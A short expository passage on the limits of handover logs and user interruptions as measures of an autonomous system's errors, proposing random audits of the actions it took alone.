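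Logs of handovers also leave out the cases the system should have handed over but didn't. User interruptions reveal only the mistakes somebody notices in time. To estimate the rest, people would have to check a random sample of the actions the system took alone.
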